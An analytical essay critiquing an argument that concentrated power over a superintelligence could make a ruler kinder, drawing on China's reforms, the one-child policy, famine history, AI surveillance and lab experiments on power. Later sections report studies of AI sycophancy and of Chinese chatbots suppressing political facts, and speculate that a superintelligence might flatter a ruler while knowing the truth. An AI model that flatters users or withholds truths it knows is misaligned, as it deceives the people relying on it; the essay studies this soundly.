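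The economist Justin Yifu Lin later estimated that the switch to household farming produced almost half of the growth in China's farm output between 1978 and 1984. Higher state prices for crops also helped. Private businesses, foreign investment and factory work for rural migrants followed. China's economy grew 1.7% a year from 1952 to 1978 and 6.4% a year afterwards, according to Jones and Olken's 2004 draft.

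The share of people in China living on less than $1.90 a day, adjusted for prices, fell from about 88% in 1981 to less than 1% in 2015. The World Bank and a Chinese government research centre estimate in *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022) that the number of poor people fell by close to 800 million, almost three-quarters of the worldwide reduction. Dylan Sullivan, Michail Moatsos and Jason Hickel (2023) dispute the timing. They measure whether people could afford basic food and shelter at the prices they actually paid, and find that subsidies kept extreme poverty low in the 1980s, but it rose sharply in the 1990s as the subsidies ended. That would make the middle years of the reforms look worse, but Chinese people are still far better fed and housed today than in 1978.

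China after 1978 is perhaps the clearest case of a dictatorship doing enormous good by becoming more competent. The Communist Party ruled both before and after that year, without free elections or a free press. But its leaders became more willing to try policies and keep the ones that worked, and hundreds of millions of people benefited.

But its leaders had strong reasons to change course besides concern for the poor. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's last major campaign, had wrecked the party's reputation, and many senior officials had suffered in it themselves. They needed growth to win back support, and they wanted protection from another Mao. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful leader from 1978, had to bargain with other party veterans who could block him. China under Deng was closer to the institutional dictatorships in Blattman and colleagues' study than to one-man rule.

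Deng also continued the practice of killing people who threatened the party. In June 1989 he sent the army to clear protesters from central Beijing, and the soldiers killed at least several hundred people, perhaps thousands. Deng knew what the protesters wanted, because they had been stating their demands for weeks.

### The one-child policy

Many of the same leaders worried that population growth would cancel out their economic gains. During the 1970s the government had already pressed couples to marry later and have fewer children, and the average had fallen from 5.8 children per woman to fewer than three. Song Jian, a mathematician who worked on missile guidance, thought this was not enough. In 1978 he met a Dutch mathematician at a conference in Helsinki and learned that Europeans were applying the mathematics of control systems to population.

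*Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, describes what Song did next. His model took the number of people of each age, moved them up a year, subtracted deaths, and added births based on the average number of children per woman. He ran it a century ahead and found that, with three children per woman, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. Song's group considered 650 to 700 million ideal, well below the existing population, and recommended that nearly all couples stop at one child. Most Chinese social scientists had no computers and could not match his precision. In September 1980 the party publicly asked its members to have only one child.

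Song's arithmetic was sound, and the leaders had no better forecast. But he treated the birth rate as something the government could adjust, as an engineer adjusts a rocket's course, and left out what parents would suffer under a one-child limit or do to avoid it. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial party school, warned at the time that one child was too few for peasants, who had no pensions and relied on their sons in old age.

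Chinese officials fined couples several times their annual income for extra children and could dismiss them from state jobs. In 1983 the government required women with one child to have a contraceptive device fitted, and couples with two or more to accept sterilisation. Doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions that year. The government relaxed the rules in 1984, and many provinces then let rural couples try again if their first child was a girl. But coercion continued. In 2012 officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to abort a seven-month pregnancy because her family couldn't pay a fine of 40,000 yuan. Many parents aborted girls, and by the mid-2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls.

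The Chinese government says that its birth restrictions prevented 400 million births and helped the country grow rich. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang reply that most of the fall in fertility came before 1980 and that much of the rest would have happened anyway, as it did in Thailand and South Korea. Daniel Goodkind (2017), the most serious defender of the official number, compares China with countries such as Vietnam and estimates that its population in 2015 was 360 to 520 million smaller than it would have been without any restrictions since 1971. His estimate includes the effect of the milder campaign of the 1970s, and it doesn't show that the reduction was worth the suffering. A better defence is that the policy helped some girls. The anthropologist Vanessa Fong found that urban parents with only a daughter put into her education what they might otherwise have spent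 on a son.

The government also had evidence that a gentler policy would work. In 1985 it let Liang test one in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, where couples could have two children if they married late and waited before having the second. Yicheng's population grew slightly more slowly than the country's between 1982 and 2000. The party still kept the one-child rule for most urban couples until the end of 2015. By then hundreds of thousands of people worked in family planning, and local governments relied on the fines, which came to about 20 billion yuan in 2012.

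Leaders could also have learned about the abuses from Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist who had taught himself law. In 2005 he collected testimony about forced abortions and sterilisations in Linyi, a city in Shandong province. The central government admitted some abuses and removed several officials, but a local court then sent Chen to prison for more than four years.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd admits that a dictatorship with perfect competence and information would still be frightening, but he expects the danger to come from exceptionally bad rulers, not typical ones. The one-child policy counts against this view because it can be explained without exceptionally bad rulers. Deng and his colleagues wanted a richer country and thought the policy's harm to women was acceptable for that goal. Herd does list among the risks a basically decent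 ruler who makes a huge moral mistake and never corrects it. He could also say that a superintelligence would feed any number of people, which would remove the reason for this policy. But a ruler who is willing to treat people as quantities in a plan could still do so for a different goal.

### Fewer killings and more propaganda

In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman describe how dictators elsewhere have become less violent. They distinguish dictators who rule by fear, through open violence and censorship, from those who rule by "spin", persuading the public that they are competent and popular. A spin dictator holds elections that he arranges to win and lets a few critical newspapers survive. He ruins opponents with lawsuits or tax charges rather than show trials, which would make him look like a tyrant.

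In Guriev and Treisman's data, fear dictators made up 60% of the dictators who took power in the 1970s but less than 10% of those who did so in the 2000s, while the share of spin dictators rose from 13% to 53%. Roughly six in ten dictators who took power in the 1980s had governments that killed more than ten people a year for political reasons, compared with fewer than three in ten of those who took power in the 2000s. Some recent killings may be better hidden, although human rights groups now look for them much harder than they once did.

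The fall in killings supports Herd's view that most dictators don't kill for the sake of killing, since most of them used another way to keep power when they found one. But Guriev and Treisman think violence became a less effective way to stay in office, not that dictators became kinder. Modern economies need educated workers, who react badly to terror, and foreign governments and journalists notice massacres. Neither reason for restraint would apply to Herd's ruler. The change is also reversible. Vladimir Putin ruled mainly by spin for years, then imprisoned large numbers of critics and invaded Ukraine.

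In Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, whom Guriev and Treisman regard as a pioneer of spin, competence reduced the harms that Lee did not want, such as disease and slums, but not political imprisonment, which he thought useful. His government housed people well, kept corruption low, and brought child mortality down to one of the lowest rates in the world. It also arrested Chia Thye Poh, an opposition politician, in 1966 and, with Lee's knowledge, held him for 23 years without charge or trial. After his release, it restricted where he could live and what he could do until 1998.

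### Sen's argument about famine and democracy

An alternative to Herd's account is that people suffer under dictators because they have no way to punish their rulers. The economist Amartya Sen is the best-known advocate of this explanation for famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he claims that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He reasons that famines are fairly easy to prevent, since they usually affect a small part of the population and a government can pay those people to work on roads or dams so that they can buy food. An elected government has to do this to survive the next election, and it learns from a free press where people are going hungry. Mao faced neither elections nor a free press when he relaunched the Great Leap Forward.

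Sen did not claim that democracy makes governments good at keeping people alive in ordinary years. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), which he wrote with Jean Drèze, compared India with China in the mid-1980s. About 12 people per thousand died each year in India and 7 in China. India had about 780 million people, so at China's death rate it would have had 3.9 million fewer deaths a year. At that rate, ordinary poverty in democratic India killed as many extra people about every eight years as the Chinese famine killed in total, using an estimate of 29.5 million famine deaths.

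Drèze and Sen attribute much of this gap to China's village clinics and schools, which Mao's government had built partly for ideological reasons. The doctrine that contributed to the famine therefore also saved many lives. India's newspapers and opposition parties attacked the government over sudden starvation but gave much less attention to children who were always slightly underfed. Chinese villagers, however, could not defend their health care when the collective farms that paid for village insurance broke up after 1979. The share of villages with insurance fell from about 90% to 5% within a few years. Sen doubts that an elected government could have let this happen with so little protest.

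A single study of death rates can't settle how much elections help. *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do* reports that democracies have lower child mortality, but only on average. Cuba, for example, has reported a lower infant death rate than the United States because it trained so many doctors.

### Whether independence ended famine in India

Cousin_it uses India to argue that suffering depends on who holds power, claiming that famine there ended with independence in 1947. Mukerjee writes in *Churchill's Secret War* that officials put the deaths in the 1943 Bengal famine at 1.5 million, but that most other estimates are twice as high. She blames the famine largely on how Winston Churchill and his advisers used India's resources for the war. British officials in India repeatedly asked London for grain, but the government sent much less than they wanted because it needed the ships elsewhere.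 Britain was a democracy with capable administrators, but Bengalis had no vote in its elections.

Independent India has had nothing comparable. In the early 1970s a long drought ruined harvests in the western state of Maharashtra, and the government at one point employed almost five million people on public works. By one estimate, the drought still caused about 130,000 extra deaths. Independence seems to have ended famines that killed millions, though it did not end all deaths from hunger.

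The timing supports cousin_it's argument less well, since famines in India were already becoming rare before independence. Several famines killed millions in the late nineteenth century, but Bengal's was the only one on that scale after about 1910. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues that nineteenth-century officials knew too little about weather, harvests and prices to respond well, and that famines became rarer as statistics and scientific knowledge improved. If Roy is right, better information saved many Indians under foreign rule, as Herd would predict. Foreign grain also helped after independence. India imported about ten million tonnes in 1966, mostly from the United States, during a severe drought in Bihar.

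Eastern Bengal had another famine in 1974, three years after it became independent as Bangladesh. The government counted 26,000 deaths, but other estimates go as high as 1.5 million. The prime minister had won an election the year before, though it was hardly fair. China has had no famine since 1962, although it has not held free elections. A dictatorship can evidently prevent famine if it is competent and wants to keep its people alive, so accountability is not the only protection.

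Accountability made a clearer difference to forced sterilisation. India's leaders feared overpopulation, as China's did, and in June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties and censored the press. Her government set sterilisation quotas, and officials withheld wages, licences and ration cards from people who refused. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in a year. When Gandhi held an election in March 1977, her party lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two of the states where the campaign had been harshest, and the new government ended the forced sterilisations. China's birth restrictions lasted more than three decades. Gandhi had reportedly called the election because her intelligence service told her she would win, so accurate information would have given her a reason not to hold it.

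## AI in present-day autocracies

Indira Gandhi relied on an intelligence service to judge the public mood. Autocrats today can use AI to read millions of posts, recognise faces in a crowd and draft advice on policy, so they ought to be harder to mislead. Most of the evidence comes from China, where researchers can compare places that got the technology early with places that got it late. This evidence suggests that governments can use machines to learn many facts that officials hide, but also that the Chinese government uses much of what it learns to find and arrest critics.

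### What officials leave out of their reports

A Chinese local official's career depends on superiors, who know little about the area except what the official tells them. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) uses leaked emails from the Communist Party's propaganda department in one prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province, to measure how officials take advantage of this. The department's staff searched websites for local complaints and listed them in regular reports, but sent only some of these reports to the province. Between January and November 2014, they recorded 1,412 different complaints and passed on 590, or 42%.

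| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Passed on to the province |
|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| Counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 71 (38%) |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 (50%) |

A county counted as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's leaders came from there or had worked there. One complaint that the department withheld described about ten officers beating people outside a provincial conference on social stability.

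The staff rarely needed to lie or delete anything because they could leave things out of their reports. Of their 643 reports from 2012 to 2014, only 20 described the overall public mood as negative. Most of the complaints stayed online, where anyone in the provincial government could have read them. Pan and Chen had records from only one prefecture, and the province may have heard about some of the abuses in other ways. But the omissions do not seem to have hurt the prefecture's party secretary, who was promoted in 2016.

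An AI that searched the same websites for the province could bypass the propaganda department entirely.

### Machines that report directly

China's air quality monitors show how much this can help. Local officials used to report pollution figures themselves, although Beijing judged them partly on the results. The economist Michael Greenstone and his colleagues (2022) found that when the government installed monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing, recorded levels of airborne particles immediately rose by 35%, because officials had been understating them. Particle pollution then fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2022. The government also closed coal boilers and polluting factories, so the monitors explain only part of the fall. Still, this is what Herd would predict when a ruler wants the same thing as the public.

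Some officials cheated. In Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the monitors' air intakes, and a court jailed several of them in 2017. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a more serious abuse. During the Covid pandemic, a phone app gave everyone in China a green, yellow or red health code, and people with a red code could not travel. In 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings and set out to protest. Local officials turned the codes of more than 1,300 of them red. Anyone in Beijing who looked at the data would have seen people at risk of spreading the virus.

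A superintelligence with its own sensors could probably detect blocked air intakes and false health codes. Premise 2 looks sound for physical facts like these, and for the false harvest reports of 1959.

### People who hide what they think

People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so the AI that a government trains on their writing learns little about dissent. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, first called this problem the "digital dictator's dilemma". His paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises.

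*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment by Yang, who took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write freely, improved it considerably. Free speech in other countries therefore made the censors' software more accurate. A ruler who censored the whole world would have no uncensored posts to train it on.

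Yang's results may understate what newer systems can do. Large language models learn from vast amounts of foreign text and are better than older systems at understanding puns and hints. In 2025 a researcher found an unsecured Chinese database of 133,000 texts for a language model to screen, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still describes self-censorship as a handicap for Chinese censors, because users keep inventing code words and foreign data only partly makes up for the missing domestic text. It is also easier to find a forbidden post than to learn what people believe but never write down.

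Bad data can also confirm a government's prejudices. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make dictators more deluded and more dangerous in this way. For example, a government might distrust one of two towns that each have 100 secret critics. If it sends 60 officers there and 40 to the other town, and each officer catches one critic, an AI that learns from the arrests will rate the first town 50% more disloyal. If the AI then assigns officers in proportion to arrests, the next year's arrests will split the same way and seem to confirm that rating.

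In a free country, journalists or opposition politicians might point out the mistake. Farrell admits that the essay made "plausibility claims" without testing them, but the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously, and it would affect even a ruler who wanted the truth. A superintelligence should be able to notice that the officers were unevenly distributed and correct for it.

### More arrests and fewer public services

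The Golden Shield Project, a nationwide police surveillance system, provides some of the best evidence on what China's government does with information about its people. Its first phase connected databases of residents to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. Its second phase added street cameras, and later facial recognition.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy. Suppose ten people in a town of 10,000 might organise a protest. Building a clinic for 1,000 would keep most of the others from joining. Jailing the ten would cost only 50, but the dictator has to know who they are. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more arrests and fewer clinics.

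To test this, Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes in those that did not have it yet. About 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Afterwards, their counties spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. The roughly 660 counties that piloted the street cameras between 2008 and 2012 each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per year. The average county detained 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. Surveillance also reduced spending on welfare and agriculture, as well as the provision of other public goods.

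Some of the extra security spending may have paid for running the system, but that can't explain the extra prisoners. Human rights groups compiled the list of prisoners and must have missed many, but this would distort the comparison only if, as the cameras arrived, they missed more in some counties than in others. Before the cameras arrived, arrests had followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Xu concludes that better-informed dictatorships make their citizens worse off.

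The system can also stop information from reaching the central government. Many petitioners travel to Beijing to complain about local officials. When a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket there, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The police learn more about the petitioner, but the central government may never hear the complaint.

### Facial recognition and protest

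In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government contracts to study how local governments respond to protests. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because the police might have been about to buy the technology anyway, the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather, since fewer people protest in a thunderstorm. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

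Facial recognition seems to help the police prevent unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. Facial recognition bought by other public agencies made no such difference. Police forces that bought more of it later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of their new hires worked at desks. This shrinks what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the winning coalition, because the ruler needs the loyalty of fewer officers. Companies that won these police contracts produced 48.6% more software within two years and became about three times as likely to start exporting it.

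Buying facial recognition gave officials a way to respond to a protest without addressing the grievances behind it. Beraja and colleagues did not measure whether officials also addressed those grievances, and they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

### The police database in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China where Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities make up more than half the population, police use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phone scanners and home visits, and identifies people for officers to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the app that officers used to enter and receive this information. The app listed 36 types of people who needed special attention. It marked people for investigation if they used too much electricity, avoided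 their neighbours or collected money for mosques with "enthusiasm". It also classed 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

According to a government bulletin that leaked later that year, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training", which meant a detention camp, and jailed another 706.

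A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, gives some of the reasons people were detained. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it. The police had recorded the length of each call to the second.

Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, searched 1.2 million phones for files on a master list of banned material and found them on about 1,400. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that more than half of these files were ordinary religious material and 9% contained violence.

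Much of this system ran on simple rules that hardly count as AI. Chinese authorities have since adopted more capable tools. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how the authorities use language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads.

Ignorance does not explain what happened to Ms. T, because the police knew about her calls in great detail and could have found out who made them by ringing the number. China's government says it was preventing terrorism, and it had some reason to worry, since attackers from Xinjiang had killed 31 people at a railway station in 2014. But the camps also made detainees study party doctrine and give up religious customs, which suggests that ideology was a motive too. A superintelligence could have told the government within seconds that Ms. T was harmless, but it could not have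 cleared someone whose offence was being too religious, because the accusation was true.

### Whether AI makes a ruler secure

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot give autocrats the control they hope for, because threats are rare. Like Stalin's police, an AI would flag mostly innocent people. If ten people in a million are dangerous and it classifies 99% of people correctly, it will flag about 10,000 innocents. Arresting them all would anger thousands of families, but raising the threshold for an alarm would let real opponents through.

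Anastasopoulos and Lian add that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. That claim seems too strong, because the result depends on the error rate. An AI that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would flag about one person in this example, not 10,000. Today's systems are nowhere near that accurate at predicting who will cause trouble, but a superintelligence that had followed everyone's conversations for years might be.

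So far, AI has not made rulers safe. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of Iranians joined the largest protests since 1979, and the government survived by shooting protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

This limits what we can learn about Herd's ruler from China. The Chinese government made more arrests when it was better informed, but it still feared revolt. Herd can reasonably say that a ruler with nothing to fear would have no reason to jail protesters. Xu's findings on public services are harder for him to dismiss. Counties spent less on these services once they had a cheaper way to prevent protests, which suggests that some of the earlier spending came from fear rather than goodwill. A superintelligence would remove that fear but also make clinics almost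 free to run, and we can't tell from Chinese counties whether a little goodwill would then be enough to keep the clinics open.

### AI advisers that flatter

Rulers can also ask an AI for advice, but today's models are prone to sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised almost anything users said. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

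In 2025, Myra Cheng and her colleagues at Stanford University found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers higher.

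Another group, led by Steve Rathje, ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People thought the flattering chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeing one was biased.

Rathje's participants were ordinary people in brief conversations, and a ruler might be more alert to flattery. But the result points to a gap in Herd's argument that a ruler would remember ordering his AI to soften the truth. A ruler who sincerely chose the adviser that seemed most objective could end up with the one that flattered him most, without giving such an order.

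### Chatbots that avoid political facts

Chinese law requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under official guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) reports on a study by Jennifer Pan and a colleague at Princeton University. They put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, and repeated this more than 100 times. DeepSeek, one of the Chinese models, answered inaccurately 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for each American model. The Chinese models also suppressed or falsified answers when the researchers asked in English.

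These models give the answers that China's rulers want the public to hear, and the rulers may use different ones themselves. A censored model often still contains the facts. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, and China's leaders could have the same done for them. However, local governments across China began using DeepSeek for office work in 2025, so answers that leave something out for political reasons could still reach the leaders through official reports.

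Censorship might also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write software, and found serious security flaws in 19% of the programs. When the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suspected that the increase was a side effect of political training but could not prove it. If so, a ruler who trains an AI to avoid certain truths may get worse answers on subjects he cares about.

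### The dispute between the US government and Anthropic

Cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept a wise adviser. He argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men and now want "a yes-man AI". His evidence is the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way.

The dispute he refers to was narrower than that. In early 2026 the US Defense Department was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of what the government had done.

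The government objected to limits on what it could do with Claude, but it did not ask Claude to agree with it. A general might want a weapon that always fires and also an adviser who tells him when he is losing. The dispute is therefore good evidence that governments will demand obedient AI, which Herd already assumes, but weak evidence that they will demand flattery.

An executive order from July 2025 is closer to what cousin_it has in mind. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and free of "ideological dogmas", and it classifies diversity, equity and inclusion as such a dogma. A government that decides which views count as dogma could end up with an AI that reflects its opinions, while believing it had asked for the truth.

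The United States also has courts that can overrule the president. A ruler whom nobody could check would have got what he wanted from Anthropic. The two exceptions protected people from the kind of surveillance and force that such a ruler might use on them.

### Whether a superintelligence would flatter

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd accepts that current AI is highly sycophantic and expects the next systems to be too. He blames the way companies train AI to be useful. But he doesn't expect the problem to last until AI is capable of taking over the world. He argues that an AI that can invent things and outwit everyone has to be good at telling truth from imagination, so one that flattered people without knowing it would be "a weak sort of ASI". A more capable AI would flatter a ruler only if asked to.

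Herd is probably right that a superintelligence would know the truth, but it might not tell the ruler. DeepSeek trained its model not to talk about Tiananmen Square, even though the model had learned about it. If a ruler's approval shapes how his AI develops, the AI could learn to please him even when it knows he is wrong.

Herd could answer that an AI that flatters a ruler who wants the truth is not obeying him. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that the AI's makers have solved a problem that today's companies have not, and that the ruler knows what he wants. Suppose Mao had asked an obedient AI in the autumn of 1959 how to meet the grain quota. If it followed only his words, it would tell him where to find the grain. If it tried to serve his deeper wishes, it might consider warning him that the villages would starve, but it would also know that he had just purged Peng Dehuai for criticizing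 the Great Leap Forward.

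## Whether secure power makes people kinder

Herd expects honest advice and complete safety to make a ruler a better person, as well as prevent particular mistakes. The British historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in the past, but he blames the struggle for power. He suggests that power nobody can take away "purifies". In the earlier inequality, he expects *w*, the weight a ruler gives to other people's suffering, to rise during a long and secure reign.

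### Herd's argument

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* starts from the premise that most people are morally flexible, meaning that how they behave, and eventually what they are like, depends largely on the situation they think they are in. Most rulers have thought they were in danger, often rightly. A deposed monarch's enemies might torture and kill him and his family, and Herd thinks such fears made many rulers worse. A ruler with the only superintelligence would be safer than anyone has ever been, so he would have little use for the instincts that help people fight off rivals.

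Safety would improve the ruler's behaviour first. Herd expects his character to change more slowly, over decades or centuries. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon and ask the AI whether they had a point, and it would answer honestly. Old grudges would fade. He would probably not make his opinions permanent, because that would limit his own freedom. Herd guesses that most people would end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping a great deal for their own projects.

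Herd uses "purifies," a slightly misleading word, to mean that reflection makes a person's values more consistent. He says this would be very bad if those values were harmful on balance. For example, a sadist who had centuries to think might become more consistently sadistic.

Herd says that psychological research indirectly supports him, but he does not discuss particular experiments. The relevant experiments support his claim about fear much better than his claim about character.

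### Leaders who fear losing their position

In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) ran five experiments on when leaders put themselves before their group. They made some volunteers leaders of small groups, with control over the other members' rewards. Some of these leaders believed their position was safe, while others believed they could lose it during the session. Other volunteers worked in groups of equals.

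In two of the experiments, the experimenter mentioned in passing that one member of the group was especially good at the task. Leaders who liked having authority and could lose it had this person hold the stopwatch, or excluded them from the group and kept someone inept. In another experiment, such leaders kept the most useful clues to themselves. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes several follow-ups with similar results. Leaders whose position was insecure put a talented subordinate in a room alone, and gave a difficult mathematics task to a student of English literature and creative writing.

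Leaders in safe positions did none of this, even if they liked authority. Maner and Case suggest that "unstable power may be more likely to produce corruption than absolute power". This finding is the best laboratory support for Herd, especially since people who like authority are the most likely to seek control of a superintelligence.

But the secure leaders behaved no better than people in groups of equals. Security removed a reason for harming the group (premise 2), but there is no sign that it made anyone kinder. The secure leaders also had nothing to gain by harming the group. Maner and Mead found that even insecure leaders stopped acting selfishly when their group was competing against another, but a ruler of the whole world would have no outside rival.

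Maner's own laboratory ran most of these experiments, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of results from independent teams.

Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen (2009) studied a different kind of insecurity in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*. In one experiment, people wrote about a time when they had power or lacked it, and a time when they felt competent or incompetent. They then chose how loud a noise a stranger would hear after giving a wrong answer. Those who wrote about having power and feeling incompetent chose the loudest noises. In other experiments, reassuring powerful people of their worth removed the extra aggression.

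An obedient superintelligence would protect a ruler from revolt, but he might still feel inadequate because it would be better than him at nearly everything. It could reassure him, but if he needed constant reassurance to stay gentle, it would be risky for anyone else to criticize him honestly.

### Secure leaders with something to gain

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another player who has no say. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, used a version of this game to test whether more power makes people more selfish. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader could do one of the following:

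- leave everyone's pay unchanged;
- give up 10 points so that followers gained;
- take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total;
- in some versions, take an extra 150 points, which cost the followers 180 in total.

Some leaders had one follower and others had three, who shared the loss.

| Estimated share of leaders who took extra points | Without the 150-point option | With the 150-point option |
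|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In every version, the followers lost 1.2 points for each point the leader took. A leader who gave the followers' losses a fixed weight would have had no more reason to take from three people than from one. The leaders may have cared less because each follower lost only 20 points instead of 60. If so, a ruler of billions could do enormous harm by causing each person a loss that seems trivial. The leaders may also have been equally reluctant to break the rules however much they took, so that the larger prize outweighed their reluctance. This second explanation would be better for Herd, because a ruler who already has everything cannot gain a larger prize.

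In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked the players what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% said such a leader would take the extra points. The leaders then made 15 decisions, and along the way some received more followers and then the larger option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the extra points, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took them in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. People who scored high on honesty took less at first, but extra power affected them about as much as it affected others. It had a stronger effect on people with high testosterone, though the researchers measured the hormone and did not vary it.

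These leaders had secure power on a small scale, because they were anonymous and nobody could remove or punish them. Many still took money from people in the same room, so safety alone does not make people kind. Herd's forecast therefore also depends heavily on abundance.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) tested the same two forms of power. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning, and leaders with more options acted more selfishly.

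### Whether power reveals character

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that the effect of power on selfishness depends on moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a weak one acted more selfishly. In the experiment, people could take up to ten points from a shared pool. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5. Among those who had written about having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5.

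Bendahan and colleagues expected honesty to protect leaders in the same way, but it did not. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and 168 leaders may have been too few to detect the effect. Still, their result deserves more weight than that of DeCelles and colleagues, because they gave people real power over other people's money, whereas the experiment by DeCelles and colleagues relied on memories of power.

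Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self* describes the theory behind findings like those of DeCelles and colleagues. Power frees people from depending on others, so they can pursue the goals they already had. If this is right, a ruler's character when he takes power would matter a great deal, because secure power would not make it better or worse.

Some evidence suggests that power also changes people. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports an experiment with 206 people, who were all told they had scored highest on a leadership test. Half became the boss of a group task and the rest shared control equally. The researchers concluded that being boss could make people more narcissistic and therefore more likely to misuse their power. Herd might answer that a real boss soon discovers his limits, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence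 would have few.

### Giving, taking and abundance

Herd says that very few people give strangers' welfare a weight of exactly zero. In 2011, the legal scholar Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred dictator games, experiments in which one player decides how much money to give another. The deciding players gave away 28% of the money on average, but 36% of them gave nothing. Those who gave nothing may still have a low positive *w*, because they may care about a stranger's gain but value keeping the money more.

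A more serious problem is that generosity in these games depends on what else the players can do. The economist John List (2007) gave both players five dollars and gave the dictator another five to keep or share. He also let some dictators take money from the other player.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something |
|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% |
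| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% |

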